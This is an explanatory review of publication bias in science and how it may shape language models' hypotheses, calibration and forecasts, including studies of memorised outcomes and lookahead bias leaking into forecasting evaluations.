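A null result is a finding of no detectable effect. Lee (2026), in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, collects several measurements of how rarely null results are published. Franco and colleagues (2014) studied experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation and found that researchers never wrote up roughly two thirds of the null results. Fanelli (2012) analysed more than 4,600 papers published across many disciplines between 1990 and 2007. The share reporting positive results was above 80% after 1999 and peaked at 88.6% in 2005.

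The clearest comparison comes from psychology, where Scheel and colleagues (2021) found positive results in 96% of 152 ordinary papers but only 44% of 71 registered reports. If 44% were the true success rate of psychologists' hypotheses, the odds of success would be 0.79 in reality and 24 in print. By the earlier selection formula, successes would then be about 30 times as likely as failures to appear in print.

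Unwritten papers probably explain only part of this. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) cites another finding from Franco and colleagues, that researchers were 60 percentage points more likely to write up strong results than null ones. If they wrote up a third of the null results, they wrote up about 93% of the strong ones, or 2.8 times the rate. That would turn a true success rate of 44% into a published rate of 69%, well short of 96%. Journals' preferences could explain some of the rest, as could researchers trying different analyses until one shows an effect. Psychologists may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas, in which case the true rate for ordinary papers is higher than 44%.

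Some positive results also depend on an easy comparison. Lee cites a review of 82 articles on machine-learning methods for solving equations of fluid flow. Of these, 93% claimed to beat the standard methods, but 79% of those claims were based on comparisons with weak versions of them.

Even published null results can sound positive. Medical researchers call writing that overstates a treatment's benefits "spin". Yun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Web of Words*, cite an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when a trial's main result was not statistically significant. In one of their examples, treatment A is described as "at least as effective as comparator B" in the original abstract's conclusion and as "not more effective" in a version without spin.

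Yun and colleagues gave 22 language models 30 such abstracts from cancer trials, along with versions that earlier researchers had rewritten without spin. The models rated how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Human experts in the earlier study had rated the versions with spin 0.71 points higher on average, and every model showed a larger difference. Many of the models could detect spin when asked about it, and the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 97% of the time. But even the models that detected spin well were swayed by it more than the experts were, so a model can detect a bias without correcting for it. The experiment tested models from 2025 or earlier on abstracts in a prompt, so it doesn't show what models learn from such abstracts in training.

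### The null result gap

Chauhan combines the shortage of null results with the poor record of replications in one number, the null result gap:

$$\Delta = \Pr(\text{presented as successful} \mid \text{published}) - \Pr(\text{true or replicates} \mid \text{published})$$

For psychology, the gap is 0.92 − 0.36 = 0.56. The 0.36 comes from the Open Science Collaboration, which repeated 100 psychology studies and found that about 36% replicated. Chauhan assumes the 0.92, which is plausible. Using the 96% found by Scheel and colleagues instead would raise the gap to 0.60. The 0.36 may understate how many of the findings were true, since a replication can fail because it was too small or the setting had changed. Chauhan describes the estimates for drug discovery (0.60) and cancer biology (0.35) as orders of magnitude too.

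Chauhan then argues that AI systems for research could amplify the gap in three stages: searching the literature, writing a summary and evaluating the result. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, whose product is 2.18. Nobody has measured any of these multipliers in a working system. Chauhan chose them as cautious round numbers after looking at related research. For example, the 1.4 for searching draws partly on Franco and colleagues' finding that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published, which doesn't measure what a search tool returns.

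The definition also requires every multiplier to be at least 1, so it can't describe a system that corrects the bias by looking for failed replications. Multiplying the psychology gap by 2.18 gives 1.22. A difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1, so Chauhan calls the result an index. The gap itself is a useful rough measure of bias in the record, but the amplification factor only illustrates how the bias might grow.

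### Models seldom propose null hypotheses

In a much larger study, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined the hypotheses that models propose. They started with 121,640 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used a language model to extract each paper's research question, background and hypotheses, and removed passages that revealed the hypotheses. Then they gave the question and background to 26 models and asked each for as many hypotheses as the paper contained.

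The researchers counted substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect is absent. They did not count the routine "no difference" hypothesis that accompanies a statistical test. One example concerned how the political mix of people's social media feeds affects their feelings about the opposing party. The authors predicted that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, reasoning that such feelings come from stable identities. GPT-4o predicted that more content from the other side would make people warmer towards the opposing party.

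Human authors proposed a substantive null in only 0.8% of papers, but every model did so less often, nearly all of them in under 0.4%. In 90.6% of the papers where humans proposed a null, none of the models did. The models still proposed nulls less often than humans when given the paper's whole introduction. Bao and colleagues repeated the test on 10,000 journal articles from 2026 that had no preprint and were very unlikely to be in any model's training data. Human authors proposed nulls in about 1.0% of these articles, and no model did so in more than 0.35%.

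Publication bias in the training text is one possible cause. Post-training is another, since it can make models too eager to please. To separate the two causes, Bao and colleagues compared three base models with their post-trained versions. After post-training, Qwen3-4B proposed 71% fewer nulls and Ministral-3B 91% fewer, but OLMo-3-7B proposed 3% more. They conclude that base models don't consistently propose more nulls. The large drops in two pairs still suggest that post-training contributes in some models, but three pairs are too few to say how often.

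A model can propose few null hypotheses and still give accurate probabilities. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance that the new feed changes nothing, a 30% chance that it makes people warmer and a 10% chance that it makes them colder. If asked for a hypothesis, it might still propose that people will become warmer, because papers usually set out to test that kind of claim. A second model that gives "no change" only a 5% chance might propose the same thing. Counting proposals would not distinguish the two models, though the first could be well calibrated and the second badly overconfident. Human authors also propose far fewer nulls than they find. In the preprints, 0.8% proposed one, while 56% of the registered reports in the psychology comparison did not get a positive result.

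In another part of the study, scientists and three models rated how likely the models' hypotheses were to be true on a scale from 1 to 9, which is closer to estimating a probability. The scientists gave weak ideas low ratings, whereas the models' ratings clustered just above the middle. Nobody ran the experiments, so the study compares the models with expert opinion and doesn't show whose ratings were better calibrated.

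Bao and colleagues also searched the abstracts of almost 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025 for statements of no effect. On average, 74% of abstracts in medicine and 77% in social science contained none. That share had been falling but rose after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. When the researchers had a model polish 100,000 abstracts from 2019, the rate of null statements stayed the same, so AI polishing probably doesn't explain the rise. Other changes in research since 2022 could. If the trend continues, future models will learn from a record with even fewer null results.

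### Forecasts of clinical trials

Lee predicts that language models will overestimate the chance that an experiment succeeds, because they learned from a literature full of successes. Lee has proposed, but not run, a test that would take 200 to 500 completed trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, give models only the information available at the start of each trial, and ask for its probability of success.

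Lee expects models to give high chances of success to trials that failed, but that alone would not show a bias. A forecaster who gives every trial a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them succeed, even though the failed trials also got 30%. The better test is whether the forecasts are too high or too low on average across all the trials, including those that succeeded.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, ran a similar test with completion instead of success as the outcome. It covered 675 cancer trials that started after 2015, all in Phase 3, the stage of large trials that usually comes before a drug's approval. Of these trials, 75.4% were completed and the rest stopped early. Fezzi gave four models each trial's design without its name and asked for the chance that it would be completed.

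| | Mean forecast | Directional error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65.8% | −9.6 points | 0.101 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | −4.0 points | 0.129 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 69.4% | −6.0 points | 0.130 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 67.3% | −8.1 points | 0.223 |
| Same forecast of 75.4% for every trial | 75.4% | 0 | 0.185 |

All four models underestimated completion, the opposite of what we would expect from Lee's argument. DeepSeek's main problem was overconfidence. It answered either 0 or 100 for 85% of the trials, and its Brier score was worse than a constant forecast's.

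The result doesn't refute Lee, because a trial that runs to the end and finds no benefit still counts as completed. Among the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's wider collection, lack of efficacy was the stated reason for only 15.7%, while trouble finding patients was the reason for 28.1%. A literature that omits ineffective drugs could lead a model to overestimate how often drugs work without changing its estimate of how often trials fail to recruit enough patients.

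Fezzi also included only trials with results in the registry, so 75.4% may not be the completion rate for cancer trials in general. If stopped trials are less likely to post results, a model that predicted the right completion rate for all trials would look too pessimistic on this sample.

The patient numbers in the prompts also revealed part of the answer. The registry replaces a trial's planned number of patients with the number who joined. For a stopped trial, that is the number who had joined by the time it stopped. The median was 296 patients in completed trials and 96 in stopped ones. Fezzi recovered the planned numbers from old versions of the registry entries and found that they didn't help predict completion at all.

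### Trials that the models already knew

A more serious problem is that the models had probably read about many of these trials. Fezzi tested this by removing each trial's name, registry number and patient count, then asking each model whether it recognised the trial. Every model claimed to recognise at least 89% of them, but such claims are weak evidence. Giving the correct registry number is stronger evidence, because nobody could guess its eight digits from a trial's design. Claude gave the exact number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek for 46% and Gemini for 43%.

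The models had also memorized many outcomes. When they stated a definite outcome, they were right 72% to 87% of the time. In another version of the test, Fezzi gave them only each trial's registry number and title and prompted them to use what they had memorized. They ranked the trials about as well as they had when given the full design.

The models' recall was also biased towards failure. Of the trials that Claude recalled as stopped, 30% had been completed, compared with 53% for DeepSeek. These errors could help explain why the average forecasts were too low. Perhaps people write more about cancer trials that stop early than about those that finish on schedule, which would make the reporting ratio less than 1. Fezzi did not test that explanation.

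A common check for memory is whether a model does worse on trials whose results came out recently. Fezzi shows that this check fails here because results usually appear about a year after a trial ends. All 675 trials had finished collecting their main data before Claude's training cutoff, and Claude could name 66% of those with results posted from 2025 onwards.

A better check uses trials whose outcomes came after the cutoff. Fezzi found 136 cancer trials that the registry first listed as completed or stopped on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cutoff date. The next table shows the chance that a model gave a randomly chosen completed trial a higher forecast than a randomly chosen stopped one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Neither set includes the patient count.

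| | 675 earlier trials | 136 later trials |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 72% | 57% |

Every model did much worse on the later trials, and the results for Gemini and DeepSeek were statistically consistent with guessing. One explanation is that the models could not recall these trials' results from training. The later trials may also have been harder to predict, since they were still running in late 2025 and were of a different kind from the earlier ones.

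Claude's training cutoff was June 2026, so its training data could have included the outcomes of 93 of the 136 later trials, while GPT-5.5's could have included none. Claude led by one percentage point on those 93 trials and by 24 points on the 43 whose outcomes neither model's training data could have included. If memory explained Claude's advantage, its lead should have been larger on the 93. This is only weak evidence against memory as the source of the difference, because only 9 of the 43 trials had stopped.

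Fezzi's average forecasts therefore mix reasoning about a trial's design with recall of its outcome. They show that these models are not uniformly optimistic about trials, but not what the models would predict for a drug absent from their training data.

### Low forecasts for biological hypotheses

Models were also too pessimistic when judging whether hypotheses were true. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, took hypotheses from three large collections of biological data, such as that a given drug raises the activity of a given gene in a given cancer cell line. They showed the models up to 16 related results and asked for the probability that each hypothesis was true.

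Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones about three quarters of the time. But the probabilities they gave were generally too low, and their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. The low probabilities are hard to reconcile with the simple idea that models learn from journals that most hypotheses are right.

However, the researchers had chosen the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. In a real laboratory, most drugs leave most genes about as active as before. If 10% of such hypotheses were true, a forecaster who gave each of them 10% would be perfectly calibrated in the laboratory but 40 points too low on this test. As in case-control studies, choosing cases by outcome changes the base rate. Telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration modestly, so the unusual base rate explains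 some of the error but probably not all.

### Predicting the results of experiments

Experiments on people give a more direct test, because researchers can compare an effect's predicted size with its actual size. A model that learned from a literature without null results should overestimate effects and miss cases where there is no effect.

Early work measured how well models predict study results. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (*Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*) collected 70 preregistered survey experiments with 476 effects and had GPT-4 answer as a representative sample of Americans would. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones and were at least as accurate as human forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (*Can large language models help predict results*) found that GPT-4 matched 119 human experts in forecasting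 the results of a large study of emotions and gender, while the older GPT-3.5 did not.

However, a correlation can't show whether a model exaggerates the size of effects. If the real effects are 1, 2 and 3 points and the model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1. Li and Ji (2026) say in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that earlier simulations, including the one by Hewitt and colleagues, got the direction of effects right but inflated their size.

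Li and Ji tested three older models on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of several messages about climate change or none. The models predicted people's answers about as accurately as two simple regressions did. But the models' estimates of how much the messages changed those answers were off by about 9 percentage points on average, compared with 4.4 for the regressions, which had the advantage of being fitted to real answers. The models overestimated some effects and underestimated others, including some effects on behaviour. They also made people too consistent. The correlation between believing in climate change and acting on it was 0.11 among real people and between 0.39 and 0.75 in one model's simulations.

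Inflated effects may come from publication bias, but they can also arise because a model's answers vary too little, as Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025) describe in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*. Researchers often calculate an effect by dividing the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers. If people's answers differ by half a point between groups and have a standard deviation of 1.5, the effect is 0.33. If a model gives nearly the same answer every time, the standard deviation might be 0.1, and the same half-point difference gives an effect of 5. When Saynova and colleagues made models answer with little randomness, 12 effects were above 4 and one reached 21.6. None of the human studies in the replication project they used had an effect above 2.

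They mainly asked whether models could predict which findings would replicate. They chose 14 studies that a large project had repeated with human participants, of which 9 had replicated and 5 had not, and ran each model through each experiment 1,000 times. The models rarely reproduced the failed findings, which suggests they had not simply absorbed the published claims. At one setting, Llama 3 gave usable answers for 11 of the studies. It reproduced none of the failed findings, but only half of those that had replicated. Missed effects were the more common error, but the sample is very small, and the researchers counted a study as not replicating whenever a model's answers were too uniform to analyse.

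Newer work using GPT-4o supports the same conclusion as the early studies. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) simulated foreign-policy decisions made by groups. The simulated effects had the right direction in five of six comparisons, but not always the right size.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) is the strongest test so far. Vivalt gave six models without web access the plans of economics experiments and asked them to predict the size of each effect. The experiments' results first appeared in 2026, after each model's training cutoff. The main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, but the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could be tested on only the 862 questions from the 21 papers released since May.

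The forecasts were only slightly exaggerated. When one of a model's forecasts was 0.10 standard deviations larger than another, the reported effect was larger by about 0.086 on average for Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, and by 0.090 for Claude Fable 5. Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers.

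The models' uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate. For each effect, the models gave a range that should contain the result 80% of the time. Five models' ranges contained it 75% to 83% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from 80%. The ranges from GPT-5.1, the oldest model, contained it 65% of the time. Effects with wider ranges were harder to predict.

These results count against the idea that current models greatly overestimate the effects in published economics, but Vivalt could only score forecasts against effects that researchers had reported. If economists don't publish experiments that find no effect, a model that has learned to expect the effects in published papers will look well calibrated when tested on more published papers. Vivalt's procedure produced 14,103 questions from the original 39 plans, and only 5,307 matched a result in the finished papers.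 Many of the others may have been worded too differently to match, but some may concern outcomes that researchers measured, found unchanged and left out. Most of the studies were preregistered randomised experiments, which Vivalt notes may limit selective reporting.

### Testing whether publication bias is the cause

None of these experiments varied how many null results a model had read. Lee mentions one study in which adding failed chemical reactions to the training data improved a model's predictions, and also suggests a test that needs no new training. For several branches of medicine, researchers could compare the share of positive results in published papers with the actual success rate in the branch's trial registry. If models made larger errors in the branches with more publication bias, that would suggest the bias was the cause.

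Nobody seems to have made this comparison yet, and it would need some care. Suppose that 90% of published results are positive in two branches of medicine, but the true success rate is 60% in the first and 30% in the second, so the second has more publication bias. A model that always answered 50% would be 10 points too low in the first branch and 20 points too high in the second. Its errors would rise with publication bias even though the literature had no effect on its answers. A fairer test would compare branches with similar true success rates but different shares of positive results in print.

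## Models that already know the outcome

The quickest way to test a model's forecasts is to ask about events that have already happened, because waiting for new ones takes months or years. But the model's training text may contain the answers, as it did for many of the cancer trials. Some researchers have told models to answer as if it were an earlier date, such as 1 January 2023, and to ignore anything later. One can check whether this works by comparing a model's scores on equally hard questions about events from before and after its training cutoff. If it does, the scores should be about the same.

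Fischhoff gave students a similar instruction, to answer as if they had not read how the war ended, and they couldn't follow it. That experiment was better controlled than the cutoff tests. Different students read different endings, most of them false, so only reading an ending could explain why students gave it a higher estimate. Models have mostly learned true outcomes, and the cutoff tests compare different questions instead of the same question with and without its answer. The tests also measure the accuracy of answers, whereas Fischhoff measured how far the students' estimates moved. The students had just read the ending, while training may leave a model with anything from exact recall to a faint association.

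### A pandemic predicted in 2019

One way to avoid the problem of unequal difficulty is to look for predictions that nobody could have made at the time. In *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, Sarkar and Vafa (2024) used 1,000 earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results with investors, from September to November 2019. They gave the opening of each call to Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, and asked what risks the company faced in 2020. COVID-19, which did not yet have a name when the calls took place, appeared in 12.2% of the answers, and still appeared in 6.8% when the prompt said to consider only information up to the call.

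Some of the leakage was harder to spot. When the researchers used calls from 2018 and asked about risks in 2019, 2.2% of the answers mentioned a pandemic or disease outbreak, compared with 8.0% for 2020. Adding "supply chain" to the search terms raised the shares to 19.7% and 26.6%. No single warning about supply chains proves a leak, because it looks like ordinary foresight and executives may have worried about supply chains more in 2019 than in 2018.

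Their other test used U.S. House elections from 2014 to 2022. Political scientists often treat very close races as coin tosses. Sarkar and Vafa gave the model biographies of the two leading candidates in 732 races, told it to use only information from before election day, and asked who was more likely to win. Even in races decided by 0.5% to 2%, it picked the winner 70% to 80% of the time. The test assumes that the biographies don't reveal the result, but they could if they came from pages updated after the election.

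Sarkar and Vafa also point out that survivorship bias can leak the future into a model even when all its training text predates the forecast. This can happen when later events affect which texts are collected. Suppose that 20 of 100 small companies and 20 of 100 large ones have a bad year. Ten of the struggling small companies then close, but only two of the large ones do. If someone later collects articles written before the closures, but only about companies that still exist, the collection will cover 90 small companies, 10 of which had a bad year (11%), and 98 large ones, 18 of which did (18%). A model trained on those articles would learn that small companies were safer, even though both groups had the same 20% risk.

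### Telling a model to forget

In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond to an instruction to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. They used 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus tournaments, of which 201 had resolved before the earliest model cutoff and 276 after the latest. They asked each question three times, with and without the instruction.

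The instruction closed 48% of the gap in Brier scores between events the models could have read about and events they couldn't. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91% of the gap, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events, such as elections, is harder to suppress. The paper's figures for the absolute size of the gap range from about 0.06 to 0.13, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

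Some leaks were easy to see. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO in 2023 and cited ratifications by Turkey and Hungary, although the instruction should have ruled out those from 2023. But a check with GPT-4o found no reference to later events in at least 98% of the models' written reasoning. The three models trained to reason at length referred to later events slightly less often than the other six, but had a larger gap (0.086 compared with 0.064 when asked for a direct answer). Reading a model's reasoning is therefore a poor way to check for leaks.

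The later questions may have been harder. Li and colleagues checked this against early human forecasts on Metaculus, which had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier questions and 0.243 on the later ones. This doesn't fully settle whether the later questions were harder for the model, because people forecast each question soon after it opened. A model that faithfully imagined itself in January 2023 would have to forecast much further ahead for an event in 2025 than for one in 2023, and should do worse on it.

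Comparing two models avoids that difficulty. GPT-5.1's training data ended in September 2024 and DeepSeek-V3.2's around the end of that year, so only DeepSeek's could include reports of events in the last quarter.

| Brier score | Questions from late 2024 | Questions after both cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.204 | 0.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.136 | 0.23 |

DeepSeek did much better than the other model on the questions whose answers it could have seen, and slightly worse on the others. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty can't explain this.

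A model can fail the test of simulated ignorance and still be perfectly calibrated about the future, so this isn't evidence of overconfidence. Suppose a well-calibrated model would give each of many events a 30% chance, but leaked knowledge moves each forecast halfway to the outcome. It then gives 65% to events that happened and 15% to events that didn't, and its average Brier score improves from 0.21 to 0.05. The model even looks underconfident, since everything it rated at 65% came true. For events after its cutoff, no outcome can leak, so it gives 30% again, and 30% of the events happen. The average score on the later questions, about 0.24, doesn't show whether the model is overconfident either. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25, and a model could score 0.24 with forecasts close to 50% or with forecasts far from 50% that were often right.

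### Measuring what a model recalls

Instead of inferring a leak from good scores, one can ask the model what it remembers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, gave Llama 3.3 70B a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price went up or down that day. The model could also answer "unknown". Their measure of recall, which they call lookahead propensity, is the total probability of the two definite answers:

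$$\text{LAP} = P(\text{up}) + P(\text{down})$$

Kodak announced on 28 July 2020 that it would receive a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares roughly quadrupled at one point the next day. The model was given only Kodak's name, its ticker symbol and the date 29 July 2020, and it assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up".

From 2012 to 2023, the measure was at least 0.95 for about 23% of the company-days tested and close to zero for about 42%. The yearly average peaked at 0.88 in 2020, when the pandemic made share prices swing. Llama's training data ended in December 2023, and the model's answers changed to "unknown" for dates almost immediately after that. For 7,806 company-days in 2024, the measure never reached 0.0001.

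Yet most of its confident answers can't have been accurate memories. After allowing for each company's and each day's average return, the expected return was only about half a percentage point higher when the model was certain of "up" than when it was certain of "down". Daily returns in the sample had a standard deviation of about four points, so accurate recall of which shares rose and fell should have produced a difference of several points. The measure captures a model's confidence in its answer rather than how much information it has about the outcome.

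Gao and colleagues then tested whether this recall affected forecasts. They had the model label 91,357 news headlines as good, neutral or bad for a company's shares, and compared the labels with the next day's returns. A label one step better went with a return 0.14 percentage points higher when recall was zero and 0.30 points higher when it was complete. In a second test, the model used earnings calls to predict how much companies would invest. Recall was much rarer in that test, and its effect was similar but smaller.

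The extra accuracy was no longer statistically detectable in 2024, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because the model recalled almost nothing that year, so there was little to compare. The labels still predicted returns in 2024, when a label one step better went with a return 0.44 points higher, compared with 0.21 points in the earlier years. Memory seems to explain some, but not all, of the accuracy of the model's earlier forecasts.

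Jingyu He's *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2026) gives several reasons for caution. Companies that a model recalls well tend to be large or in crisis, and headlines about them may be more informative. The question about a date may also bring up different memories than the headline does. For example, a model might recall nothing from "29 July 2020" but a great deal from "Kodak triples on loan".

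A counterexample in the same discussion shows that the test can miss even a perfect leak. Suppose the model remembers half of the outcomes exactly and makes the best possible honest forecast for the rest. The remembered forecasts equal the outcomes, so the outcome rises one point for each point the forecast rises, a slope of one. The honest forecasts have the same slope on average because they are unbiased. The test detects a leak only when the two slopes differ, so it misses this one, although half the forecasts are copied answers.

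### Blurred memories of economic data

Official statistics are useful for studying recall because each figure has a known value, a known publication date and often several later revisions. In *Total Recall?*, a US Federal Reserve study, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly American figures going back to the 1940s. Its recall was excellent for unemployment and much worse for growth in GDP, the total output of the economy. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.07 percentage points for the unemployment rate and 1.07 for GDP growth.

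Statisticians publish a first estimate of GDP growth and then revise it, sometimes years later. The model mixed the two versions. When Crane and colleagues asked for the revised figure, its answers were best described as a mix of 59% revised figure and 41% first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the mix was 66% first estimate and 34% revised figure. If the first estimate was 2% and the revised figure 4%, the model would give about 2.7% as the first estimate. An economist using the model to imitate a forecaster of the time would be including information that the forecaster didn't have.

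A quarter's figure can also blend with those of neighbouring quarters. Crane and colleagues looked for this by asking for first estimates while telling the model not to use any later data. They then compared two quantities:

$$\text{recall error}_t = \text{actual growth}_t - \text{recalled growth}_t$$

$$\text{surprise}_{t+1} = \text{actual growth}_{t+1} - \text{growth that forecasters expected}_{t+1}$$

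The expected growth comes from a survey of professional forecasters during quarter $t$. Suppose growth was 2% in the spring, and forecasters expected another 2% in the summer but got 5%, a surprise of +3 points. If the model's figure for spring growth is a weighted average of 80% spring growth and 20% summer growth, it is 2.6%, and the error (actual minus recalled growth) is −0.6 points. If summer growth had been −1%, a surprise of −3 points, the model's figure for the spring would have been 1.4%, an error of +0.6 points.

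The errors therefore run in the opposite direction to the surprises. A model that used only earlier data might make much larger errors, but they should be unrelated to the surprises, because a surprise is by definition something well-informed people could not foresee. If the two are related, information from the summer has affected the model's recall of the spring. The test detects this leak from the pattern of the errors, so it works even when the model's recall is not suspiciously accurate.

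In the simplest version of the test, Crane and colleagues found no connection between the surprise and the recalled figure. They found one after accounting for growth in the quarter itself and the two before it, and for the growth that forecasters expected next. A surprise one point higher then went with a recalled figure about 0.27 points higher for 1960–1989, and 0.16 points higher for 1990–2024 excluding the pandemic year of 2020. The connection disappeared again when they combined all the years. Crane and colleagues call the evidence preliminary, and it also depends on the professional forecasters having used the available information well. If they overlooked something in the spring, the summer's "surprise" was partly predictable.

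The model also made mistakes about when figures were published. For each day in the 60 weeks from January 2014, the researchers asked it which month's figure was the latest available for each of 13 economic indicators. On 20.2% of days, most of its answers for at least one indicator named a figure that was not out yet. Out-of-date answers were even more common. When the researchers told it to name a new figure if it was at least 51% sure, it gave fewer out-of-date answers but named more unpublished figures.

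These imprecise memories may explain why the model's "forecasts" of the past were good but not implausibly good. For 1995 to 2019, they were about as accurate as the professionals' forecasts and often somewhat better. Later data could have made the model's forecasts more accurate, while its poor recall of the actual figures made them less so.

### Putting the outcome in the prompt

A closer copy of Fischhoff's experiment puts the outcome in the prompt and measures how far the model's answer moves. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) ran an early large test of this kind in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. They tested 20 models for 30 biases, with 1,000 invented management decisions for each bias. Each decision came in two versions that differed only in the detail meant to trigger the bias.

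In the hindsight test, the model read a verbal assessment by independent evaluators and had to infer their estimate of some quantity. One version added the true value, which the evaluators had not known. A shift towards the true value counted as hindsight bias. In the survivorship test, the model had to assess how useful some characteristic was for telling good cases from bad ones. One version gave figures for both groups, for example that 93% of successful suppliers and 92% of failed ones had a certain certificate, which makes the certificate almost useless. The other version gave only the figure for the successful suppliers.

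The score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. If a model rated the certificate's importance 3 out of 7 when given both figures and 6 when given only one, the score would be (6 − 3) / 6 = 0.5.

| | Average of 20 models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 405B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivorship bias | 0.41 | 0.79 | 0.82 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Hindsight bias | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

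The average scores were clearly positive for both biases. Some of the most capable models had the highest survivorship scores, while GPT-3.5 Turbo showed no survivorship bias. The smallest Llama model had low scores, but it failed to choose an answer in a third of all the tests, so its scores are not a sign of good judgement.

The survivorship scores are hard to interpret because they could partly reflect sensible reasoning from incomplete data. A reader who learns that 93% of successful suppliers have a certificate, and hears nothing about the failures, can reasonably suspect that fewer of the failures have it. Learning that 92% of them do should then lower the rating. The hindsight test has a milder version of the same problem. Competent evaluators' estimates are usually close to the true value, so that value is a fair clue to what they estimated. Fischhoff makes the same point about people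 with an urn example.

These tests show how models from 2024 and earlier used information in a prompt. They don't show that training on biased text caused the models to respond this way, or that the models would be overconfident when the prompt doesn't include the outcome.

### How leaks flatter a forecasting score

Researchers can end up testing a model's memory even if they never ask it to pretend not to know the outcome. Answers can leak into a test through trick questions like the one described earlier about Queen Elizabeth's hundredth birthday, and Paleka and colleagues describe several other ways.

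Stated cutoff dates are unreliable for forecasting tests, because companies publish them to tell users when answers may be out of date. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 replied that it had no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct date of 15 November. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were already discussing a November visit in October. Text that a company adds to every conversation can also include later news, such as who the current president is.

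Many forecasting systems also search the web, using a filter meant to hide pages written after the forecast date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to pages from before that month. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Even correctly dated results can hint at later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for "jan 6" limited to the years before 2020 returned an article on how the Electoral College works. Congress has long counted the electoral votes on 6 January, but the public didn't strongly associate the date with politics until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021.

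Filtering out every page that reveals the answer doesn't fully solve the problem. An article that confidently predicted the wrong result in March may include a correction added in June. The filter then deletes the whole article, so the model never sees the misleading prediction that a forecaster in March would have had to weigh.

A model may also find other people's forecasts. For example, in May 2023 people on the betting site Manifold began giving odds, with reasons, that an AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that copies such odds will match the human crowd without doing any forecasting, so a claim that it forecasts as well as people do may be circular.

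Questions written from later news stories can also reveal their own answers. One set asks whether someone will find a body inside a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would think to ask unless it had happened. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in that set correctly.

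Paleka and colleagues had no proof that fixing these problems would lower others' published scores. But leaks of this kind can make a model look well calibrated when it isn't, because the model is highly confident in leaked answers and those answers are correct. Since the training text of a fixed model can't contain anything written after its release, the release date is a safer starting point for a test than the stated cutoff. The safest test is to ask about events that have not happened yet and wait for the results.

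## Model forecasts scored against real events

Prediction markets and forecasting sites are a convenient source of questions about events after a model's training cutoff, because they publish exact terms in advance and record the answers. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, while on Metaculus they submit probabilities. Researchers can ask a model the same questions and compare its forecasts with what happened.

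### Calibration after the training cutoff

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 Kalshi questions that resolved in October and November 2025, after the models' stated cutoffs. The answer to 40% of the questions was yes. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an ECE of 0.12 and a Brier score of 0.227, compared with a Brier score of 0.24 for a constant forecast of 40%.

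| Claude's forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Events that happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 110 | 16% | 25% |
| 30% to 70% | 130 | 50% | 43% |
| Above 70% | 60 | 84% | 63% |

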